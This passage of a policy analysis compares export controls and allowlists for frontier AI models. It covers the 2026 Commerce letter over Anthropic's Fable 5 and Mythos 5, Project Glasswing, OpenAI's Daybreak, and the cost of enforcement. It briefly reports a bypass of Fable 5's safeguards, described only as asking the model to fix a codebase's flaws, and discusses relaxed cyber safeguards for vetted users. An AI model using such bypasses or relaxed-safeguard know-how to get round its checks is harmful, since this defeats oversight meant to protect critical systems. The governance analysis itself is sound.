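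The assumption about Chinese companies came into doubt a week after BIS announced the framework, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model with reasoning abilities close to those of OpenAI's o1. Goujon and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek's API price was about 4% of OpenAI's. A control on closed weights could not prevent a customer in the middle tier from downloading R1.

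R1 damaged the case for controlling chips much less than the case for controlling closed weights, although the evidence on chips was mixed. Dutch and Japanese companies could still service the chipmaking machines they had already sold to China, because their governments had declined to forbid it. The press reported that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had doubled the share of usable AI chips on one production line, from 20% to 40%. Huawei had time to stockpile advanced memory chips because the press had warned of a control on them six months before it came. But DeepSeek itself called its limited access to chips a significant obstacle, and the Rhodium analysts did not think DeepSeek's efficiency removed the need for large amounts of computing power.

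They also criticised the design for splitting the EU's single market between tiers and for giving middle-tier countries no way to move into the favoured group, although a government could double its country's allocation by cooperating.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. In June 2026 lawyers were still describing the rule as unenforced rather than repealed. There is therefore no record of how buyers would have responded to the offer,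 so analysts have to estimate the framework's effects from its text.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had recently released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group. According to Reddie, an Amazon researcher then reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

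The letter required an individual licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a bypass.

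BIS calls this kind of document an "is informed" letter and uses it to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules would allow. BIS has regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider restriction. Just Security's contributors found the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign person.

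The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's lawyers examined:

- **Emerging technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

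Neither ground fits the letter easily. The emerging-technology statute refers to a process of interagency review and public notice. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether the department had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The military-intelligence rule suits a private letter better, but it concerns named countries, while the department's letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer.

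Both grounds also depend on the model being an item that BIS can control, and on access to it being an export. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item. Mayer Brown's lawyers also infer that BIS lacked power over remote access because Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would grant it. The bill is modest evidence, since legislators also write bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Because the letter has been withdrawn, the court may never rule on the question.

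### The suspension and its end

Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Lutnick had threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, according to Bloomberg News, and each foreign user the company failed to identify could have been a violation. Reddie says the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but the company's technical explanation is enough to account for it.

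The government then lifted the control in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption of 26 June for approved users of Mythos 5 also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This removed the deemed-export problem for those organisations. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed under control. The difference in users may explain why the model with weaker safeguards was released first, since the government could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

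On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that he thought Anthropic's changes had reduced those risks. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

No licence requirement survived, but a less formal condition may have. According to Axios, the letter of 26 June recorded Anthropic's commitment to cooperate with officials on standards, protocols and the release of the two models, without giving details. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what the company promised, whether the promise covered later models, or what would happen if the company broke it. A full description of the regime should include the commitment and mark its details as unknown.

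### Sorting by country and sorting by nationality

The framework and the letter share a legal basis in export control, but their answers to the six questions differ almost throughout.

| Question | AI Diffusion Framework | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must ask? | Exporters of chips or weights; data-centre operators seeking approval | Anthropic |
| For what? | Permission to send or transfer chips or covered weights | Permission to give any foreign national access to two models |
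| Who decides? | BIS, with other departments | The Commerce Department |
| By what test? | Published: location, headquarters, amount of computing power, security | Not published |
| How long does it take? | A target of 30 days for complete applications from favoured-country data-centre operators | No period set; the control ended after 18 days |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of approval, refusal of licences, other legal penalties | Civil and criminal penalties |

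The two also need different information about users. To apply the framework, an exporter had to know where a company operated, where it was headquartered and who ultimately owned it. A business can document this once, and it seldom changes. The number of parties was also manageable, because few organisations buy thousands of chips or need their own copy of a frontier model's weights.

Complying with the letter required knowing each individual's nationality, but an internet address gives only a rough idea of where a user is. Even perfect information about location would not be enough. A rule based only on location would admit a German engineer working in Ohio and might refuse an American on holiday in Berlin, while a rule based only on nationality would do the reverse.

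Checking users' nationality is even harder when the customer is a business. A hospital may connect its own software to a model through a single API account, and the provider then receives requests without knowing which doctor or nurse typed them, so only the hospital could check their nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for this.

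A regulator should establish what providers can know about their users before choosing how to sort them. If providers know only location, a tiered rule by country is workable, though users in a refused country can disguise their location. To exclude certain nationalities, the regulator has to either allow time to build a nationality check or accept that the provider will shut out everyone it cannot identify. An allowlist of organisations avoids this problem by making each organisation responsible for its staff, which is how Mythos 5 became available again on 26 June.

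### Lasting denial and a temporary stop

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Their main evidence is that after three years of tightening chip restrictions, Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than before. They suggest that the restrictions may have sped this up by pushing China to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

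These figures show that Chinese models reached the market despite the controls, but the controls may still have had an effect, because the gap might have closed faster without them. China's share on OpenRouter probably overstates its position in the market as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models, and many who rely on OpenAI or Anthropic buy from them directly.

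Graylin and Rosenwasser also object that the June letter locked most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of their technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the problem, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. But a laboratory that lost even a quarter of its engineers would have been slower to repair the safeguards that had alarmed the government.

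The same paper accepts that there was a case for acting, because if the safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos failed, a hostile actor could gain real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. A short stop needs much less to go right than lasting denial does. It can be worthwhile even if a substitute is certain to appear within months, provided none is available yet and someone uses the time to fix the fault.

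Anthropic disputed the first of these conditions. It said the reported bypass consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, the denial window for that capability was zero, and the suspension did not keep it from anyone. However, the bypass may have allowed more than was demonstrated. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had judged too risky for general release. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the reported capabilities gave the government's fear some factual basis, although they questioned its legal reasoning.

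Much depends on whether the bypass was narrow or opened up most of what Mythos can do. Anthropic said thousands of hours of testing had found no broad bypass, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the question. The House members asked for one, and asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

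The second condition held, since Anthropic built a filter against the bypass before Fable 5 returned. That supports a pause, but it is much weaker evidence for a worldwide licence requirement. If the purpose was to keep Fable 5 offline until the filter was ready, an order suspending the model would have done so without the pretence of sorting users by nationality, and Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working. But no statute clearly gave the government power to order a domestic recall, whereas export law was available that afternoon. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. That power would belong with licensing, and export control would be left to deal with foreign recipients.

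### After the withdrawal

No general rule replaced the letters withdrawn in June. Mayer Brown's lawyers described one way to write such a rule. BIS could define the technical characteristics that concern it and publish them in its control list's holding category for technologies it has not yet classified. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered, and BIS would not have to single out one company.

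BIS's later rule on remote access, published in November 2026, covers the use of advanced chips, not access to finished models. It gives providers notice and a published standard, which the June letter did not. A developer with a new model still has to consider that BIS once treated hosted access as an export, withdrew the order without renouncing the theory behind it, and could send another letter.

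## Describing an allowlist

Under an allowlist, the provider refuses everyone by default and admits only the users it picks out. With a release licence or an export rule, officials have to pick out what to refuse. Once an authority approves a model, any customer can sign up for it, and an exporter can sell freely unless the rules restrict the item, the country or the buyer.

An allowlist differs from a list of banned customers in how it treats customers nobody has checked. Suppose a criminal group registers a new software company. If the provider works from a list of banned customers, the company gets the model, because no one has had a reason to ban it. Under an allowlist, the company can't get the model until someone has checked it, but neither can a small water utility. Honest users have to wait until the selector reaches their applications, so an allowlist does the least harm when few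 people need the model.

### The Validated End-User programme

Governments used such lists long before advanced AI models existed. BIS created the Validated End-User programme in 2007 for buyers in China and extended it to India later that year. Once officials had validated a factory, any American exporter could ship specified items to it without a licence for each sale.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments considered whether the buyer made civilian products, had obeyed export rules in the past and would let American officials inspect its site. The committee had 30 days to decide on a complete application. It had to approve a buyer unanimously but could remove one by majority vote.

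In 2007, the chipmaker SMIC was among the first five companies that BIS approved. In December 2020 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List because of its alleged ties to the Chinese military, which meant that exporters needed a licence to supply it. The original approval may have been reasonable at the time, but companies change, so a list needs repeated checks. Members can also lose their place without doing anything wrong. In August 2025 BIS announced that the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix would lose their status at the end of the year, citing a change of policy.

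The data-centre operators that BIS planned to approve under the Diffusion Framework would have had a similar status. AI developers wrote the allowlists of 2026, which govern access to hosted models instead of shipments.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started its allowlist for the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company did not plan to release it generally. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

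On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. The criterion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is that a successful attack on the member's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

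Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names two of them, citing a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Outsiders can therefore compare the criterion with the launch partners but not with most of the list.

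In October Anthropic moved from choosing members to inviting applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access adds tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. All three include Mythos models, and each tier relaxes more of the cyber safeguards than the one before. Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access.

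### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity so that OpenAI's models would refuse fewer of their security requests. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These round figures describe a planned scale and are less exact than Anthropic's counts. OpenAI also objected to closed lists, saying it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

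OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differed in May. Ordinary users who asked GPT-5.5 for a program demonstrating a published security flaw got a refusal or a safer alternative. Verified users got the program, but the model would not run it against a live computer. GPT-5.5-Cyber would also run it, but OpenAI offered that version only to a limited group that protects critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so the list controlled which requests the model would carry out more than how skilled it was.

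In August OpenAI reorganised access under Daybreak, its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue gives approved users its general models with fewer refusals, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue helps more with routine defensive work, which the test did not cover. Because the tiers differ so much on the riskiest tasks, the total number of Daybreak users would be a poor guide to how many people can use its most dangerous functions.

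OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra further. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was the first model that OpenAI classed as having critical cyber capability, and it went to Daybreak customers on 3 September before a broader release. Only a small group of "alpha testers" had access to its full cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's safeguards, but by late November it had done so only in part. Under OpenAI's published access rules, Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also held Red approval.

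### From application to removal

Two of the three lists below took applications, while Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members itself.

| Question | Validated End-User programme | Project Glasswing, April to June 2026 | Cyber Verification Program, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ask? | The foreign buyer, or an exporter on its behalf | No open application; Anthropic selected members | The user or its organisation |
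| For what? | Specified items without separate licences | Mythos, for defensive security work | Fewer cyber safeguards, in three tiers |
| Who decides? | A committee of government departments | Anthropic, with government involvement | Anthropic; jointly reviewed with the US government in the top tier |
| By what test? | Civilian use, past compliance, openness to inspection | Harm that an attack on the member could cause; security | Identity, type of work, evidence of skill and security |
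| How long does it take? | 30 days | No published period | Target of two days, two weeks or no set period, by tier |
| What follows a breach? | Removal, refusal of licences, legal penalties | Loss of access | Narrowing or loss of access |

Identity is the easiest thing to check. An individual who applies to Anthropic's programme may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can point to a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. This evidence shows that a firm does security work, but not that every employee is honest, so Anthropic also requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices for Red Team Access.

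Both companies limit approved use to systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Anthropic also caps Red Team Access at 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. An organisation that exceeds its cap in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. The approved organisation chooses which staff get access, but in these two tiers it may add only people from the team named in its application.

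To detect misuse, the provider needs a record of what users did. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes storing data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The company exempts some customers that already have agreements preventing it from keeping their data. For these customers, it loses some of the monitoring that makes a hosted allowlist easier to enforce than a list of factories.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. That lets it act within minutes, which matters if an attack is under way. It also means a hospital relying on the model has no independent body to appeal to if the company makes a mistake.

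### Organisations and individuals

A list of organisations is manageable because it is short and each member has contracts and a reputation to lose. But careful review is slow, and Anthropic has had more requests for Red Team Access than it can review within its two-week target.

Schemes in which individuals verify themselves can grow much faster, since software can compare a face with a passport. They also reach independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code. But a genuine passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do, and a person can lie about their work more easily than a company with public accounts can.

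By late 2026 both companies accepted applications from both individuals and organisations, but individuals could apply only for Defense Access at Anthropic and only for Blue at OpenAI. In August OpenAI had said that approved individuals could also use Red, but by November OpenAI accepted Red applications only from organisations, with a few exceptions for existing users.

OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" and to automate the decisions over time. Its Daybreak rules also consider an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Somebody has to judge that ability, which is less objective than checking a passport, and large, well-known firms will find it easier to show what they would contribute.

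### The White House and the choice of users

The White House influenced the lists before the summer. In April it blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand Glasswing from about 50 organisations to 120, citing national security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. If the 70 organisations it held back were among the 150 that Anthropic admitted on 2 June, the block delayed their access by several weeks. Officials then exempted named users of Mythos 5 from the June export control and approved the first recipients of GPT-5.6.

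In July the government's role reportedly became ongoing. Constantin relayed a CNBC report of 17 July, based on two unnamed people, that the administration now had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak. The administration made these decisions through Gold Eagle, which Anthropic describes as a coordinated effort to fix software flaws. The White House said that participation was voluntary.

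Anthropic's later statements support part of this account. In August the company said it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with" the government, and its October rules describe a joint review of every application for Specialized Access. These statements confirm that officials take part, but not that they can veto an application. OpenAI's rules mention only its own review. An analyst comparing regimes should therefore treat the top tier as a possible government allowlist and the lower tiers as part of the baseline, since the developers would probably run those anyway.

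### The head start

The main argument for an allowlist is that defenders and attackers can use the same skill to find software flaws. If defenders get a model with this skill first, they can repair software before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to do this.

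An allowlist that favours the producers of widely used software can protect many more people than it admits. When the maintainers of an operating system fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have no access to Mythos. One of the model's early finds was a 27-year-old flaw that allowed an attacker to remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

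However, finding a flaw doesn't protect users until it is fixed. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that its own open-source project found 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which the software's maintainers accepted 458. About a quarter of the issues had therefore led to an accepted fix. Some of the others may have been false alarms or still under review, but the count of issues found overstates the protection so far. Users also have to install each fix, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

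The other uncertainty is how long defenders have. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI released Astra three months later, though it restricted the dangerous functions. Attackers were not waiting for such models either. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. This weakens the claim that an allowlist gives defenders a lasting lead, but early access still helps, because an organisation that fixes half its serious flaws in time leaves half as many to attack.

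The argument works best for a small group of software producers and a short period. It does not justify keeping the list small after these producers have had access, because most of the people still waiting by then are defenders who have their own systems to check.

### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its list of 200 covered at most one in a thousand of them. A local hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but Microsoft will not find the flaws in the hospital's own booking system.

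Foreign institutions also had trouble getting access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) noted at the start of June that Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos and that the EU had been offered it, but that most other governments and central banks had neither access nor an offer. Germany's central bank had publicly asked for European access. In May a Singaporean minister told parliament that his government had no direct access and should not assume it would always get new models early. Governments without access have a reason to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones.

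Both developers have tried to reach more defenders without giving them direct access. Since August, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-checking product, have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their software and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot instruct the model to write an attack. According to TechInformed, OpenAI plans to use security companies and sector bodies as intermediaries, rather than choosing unrestricted release or a small closed list. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

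These arrangements make exclusion less harmful, because many small defenders want the repair rather than the model. They are less useful to a researcher with an unusual system that no existing product can scan. They also make small defenders depend on a vendor that the developer has approved.

### The selector's power

Whoever controls the list can give one company an advantage over its competitors. The security software companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners of Glasswing, while many of their rivals waited. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company that finds flaws first can sell better protection, so an early place on the list is worth money even if the developer gives it for good reasons.

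The developers also sell their own security products. Anthropic's Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2, while other companies need Anthropic's approval for each product they want to build on Mythos and cannot yet let customers prompt the model. This restriction guards against possible misuse by customers, though it also keeps potential competitors out of part of the market. Axios reports no case of a developer refusing a rival to protect its own product, but outsiders would struggle to spot one when the list is unpublished.

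If officials made the choice instead of the developer, political interests would replace commercial ones. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. The Validated End-User programme partly addressed these questions. BIS published the factors it considered and the names of approved companies, so a rejected company could at least see which competitors had been approved.

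### Signs of failure

A list that never grows is failing at its stated purpose, unless few users qualify. Glasswing grew from about 50 members to 200 in eight weeks, then opened to applications. The number of users in each tier since then would show whether growth has reached the higher tiers or only the lowest. The number of applicants waiting would also help, because a queue can grow faster than the list.

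Unexplained refusals are harder to interpret. A developer may have to keep some reasons secret so that criminals don't learn how to pass the next check, but an honest applicant who gets no reason cannot correct a mistake. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days and suggests stronger evidence, though it promises neither an explanation nor an appeal. The model can also refuse particular tasks from approved users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates. If legitimate users keep getting refusals for work that their tier covers, they have to do that work without the model despite being approved.

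Approved users may also pass access on. An employee could share an account, or a company could connect the model to a product that anyone can use. OpenAI forbids resale and third-party access through Daybreak. It also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, only from internet addresses that the customer has registered. Neither measure would catch an approved employee who ran requests for a friend and sent on the answers. To notice that the work did not match the employee's job, the provider would have to store records and have someone read them. A provider's report that it removed no users is therefore reassuring only if the provider also says how many accounts it examined.

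## Estimating what each regime costs

A full estimate of a regime's cost covers four things: running the regime, complying with it, the benefits lost when legitimate users are refused or have to wait, and reduced competition. For example, if a government spends $5 million reviewing a model while the model's users lose $50 million because they cannot use it yet, counting only the government's spending makes the review look much cheaper than it is. Different people bear these costs, so an analyst should estimate each one before adding any of them together.

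### Who pays

Taxpayers usually pay to run a regime, but agency budgets don't show what other work officials give up to run it. Executive Order 14409 provided no new money, for example, but the staff who build and run its tests could have been doing something else. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises a related concern, that keeping models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems.

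Inspections add to the cost if a regime covers hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that, if rules applied only to very large AI development projects in data centres, inspections would cost about the same as, or less than, the checks that states already accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The estimate includes the cost of disrupted economic activity and assumes that developers could not escape the rules by using ordinary commercial chips.

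Under an allowlist, the developer may do much of the work of vetting customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that after the June export controls ended, the US government went back to letting companies decide which customers were safe to serve. That moved the cost of vetting to the companies, but their announced spending is a poor guide to how much it is. Mint's *Futile to resist?* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits alongside Glasswing, but those credits pay for defenders to use the model, not for staff to check applications.

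The cost of compliance falls mainly on whoever must apply. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying the hours of work by their hourly cost, then adding the cost of lawyers, outside assessors and new software such as a nationality check. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, points out that a provider entering a new market pays both to comply with its rules and to adapt the product. If a country has few customers, the provider may decide not to enter, leaving people there without access even though no rule excludes them.

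Legitimate users lose benefits, and sellers also lose when a control stops a sale. For example, Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers export controls on the Dutch company ASML's sales of chipmaking machines to China necessary, but finds that they put pressure on the revenue that funds ASML's research, which also benefits American AI companies. If analysts measure a model's value to its customers before subtracting the price, that value already includes what the seller would have earned, so adding the seller's loss would count it twice.

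Reduced competition harms excluded companies first, then customers, who may face higher prices or fewer choices. These harms take years to appear, so early estimates have to rely on signs such as the number of developers near the frontier and what they charge.

### Why the cost of control rises

Running a regime can become more expensive even if its rules never change. Sytsma (2026) explains why in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework published by the research organisation RAND. Once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor weighs what the capability is worth to it against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth having as that cost falls.

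The authority will tolerate only a certain amount of access. As the cost of access falls, private demand exceeds that amount by a wider margin, and the authority has more actors to keep out. The regime fails if enforcement requires more than the authority can sustain.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Let *N* be the number of actors for whom the capability is worth more than it costs, and *A* the number the regime tolerates. If keeping out each of the others costs *k* a year, enforcement costs *k* × (*N* − *A*) a year, and the regime can hold as long as its budget covers that. Suppose *A* is 50, *k* is $200,000, and *N* grows tenfold each time the cost of acquiring the capability falls tenfold.

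| Cost of acquiring the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to keep out | Yearly cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| $10 million | 100 | 50 | $10 million |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 950 | $190 million |

Between the last two rows, demand rises tenfold but enforcement costs rise nineteenfold, because the regime still tolerates only 50 actors. With a budget of $50 million a year, the authority can keep out 250 actors. It runs out of money once acquisition costs fall to about $3.3 million.

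Sytsma concludes that tools that make a capability more expensive to acquire, such as export controls and cloud access rules, gain a limited amount of time. They deter actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost. If a rule doubled the cost from $10 million to $20 million in the example, the number of interested actors would fall from 100 to 50 and the regime would have nobody to keep out. But a foreign intelligence service that valued the capability at $1 billion would still want it, and the effect on the others would disappear once the underlying cost had halved.

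The authority can extend this period by choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. If automated screening halved the cost of keeping out each actor, the same budget would last until acquisition costs fell to about $1.8 million. In Sytsma's framework, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the example, the government cannot stop the capability from getting cheaper, but it can improve its enforcement methods or increase the budget.

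Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences and to control whatever else an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that might include laboratory materials, which may stay scarce after the model has become easy to get.

Sytsma presents the framework as stylised, so it is more useful for explaining how costs change than for predicting when a particular regime will fail. An analyst would have to estimate how much different actors value a capability, which the actors who matter most have reason to hide. Sytsma also assumes in the example that every dollar of enforcement keeps someone out. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a regulated company that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its conduct, so the regulator has to detect the violation again. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring may only give the regulator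 more work.

Higher costs can also push users towards suppliers that society cannot monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines how users move between monitored and unmonitored channels when policy changes the channels' relative costs. The move may help, make little difference or speed up uncontrolled proliferation. If a security company gives up on a slow allowlist application and downloads an open-weight model, the regime has delayed the company's work, and society cannot monitor how the company uses the model.

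### How fast prices are falling

Most published estimates show that the price of a fixed capability has fallen, but they differ widely on how fast. Most measure the price per million tokens, which are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of output from a GPT-4-level model fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 in early 2025, a more than fortyfold drop, or about sixfold a year.

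The median price of all models on sale fell from about $30 to under $0.50 between early 2023 and early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That is about a fourfold fall each year. The models on sale at the end were different from those at the start and often better, so these figures don't measure the change in price of a fixed capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall in the price of a given level of capability, about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The estimate combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. The posted prices of existing models barely moved, so almost all the improvement came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1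 and GPT-5 mini went on sale, and there was no decline between January and July 2026.

Zhu cites estimates of faster price declines: about tenfold a year from Appenzeller, five- to tenfold from Gundlach and colleagues, and ninefold to 900-fold from Cottier and colleagues, depending on the capability. These studies track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole market. They also cover different periods. The cheapest model is the better guide for Sytsma's problem because a misuser needs only one model, but even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than those studies found.

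The price of a completed task can move differently from the price of a token. If the price per token halves but a newer model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data do not establish any fall in cost per task after adjusting for quality, but they do not refute that estimate either, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in mid-2026 and for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

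The disagreement matters a great deal to a regime that works by raising costs. A rule that doubles the cost of a capability buys as much time as the underlying cost takes to halve:

- about 16 months if costs fall by 40% a year;
- just under four months if they fall tenfold a year;
- about three months if they fall thirteenfold a year.

An analyst should therefore test a regime at both a slow and a fast rate, and allow for sudden falls when new models appear.

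Some of the recent decline in API prices may not last. *AI Token Futures Market* argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling below marginal cost to win customers. More importantly, API prices measure the cost of using a model, not of acquiring one. A misuser who cannot use the hosted model may have to train another, steal the weights or run an open-weight substitute. For training, Ball's estimate that a developer needs about a fifth as much computing power each year as the year before is more relevant than API prices.

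In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two results of cheaper training. More actors can reach a given level of performance, and each actor can reach a higher level than before, so the biggest investors may stay ahead. Leicht similarly notes that frontier capabilities have become more expensive while older ones have become cheaper. A regime that raises its threshold with the frontier can therefore keep the number of developers it supervises small, but it stops controlling older models, including any that are still dangerous.

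### Pricing a delay

The simplest way to estimate the benefit lost to delay is to multiply three numbers: the monthly benefit to all legitimate users if they had access, the share of that benefit that would go to users who are refused, and the number of months they wait. Suppose a new model would bring legitimate users $100 million a month in extra benefit. If a regime refuses access for four months to users who would get 30% of that benefit, the loss is $100 million × 0.3 × 4, or $120 million.

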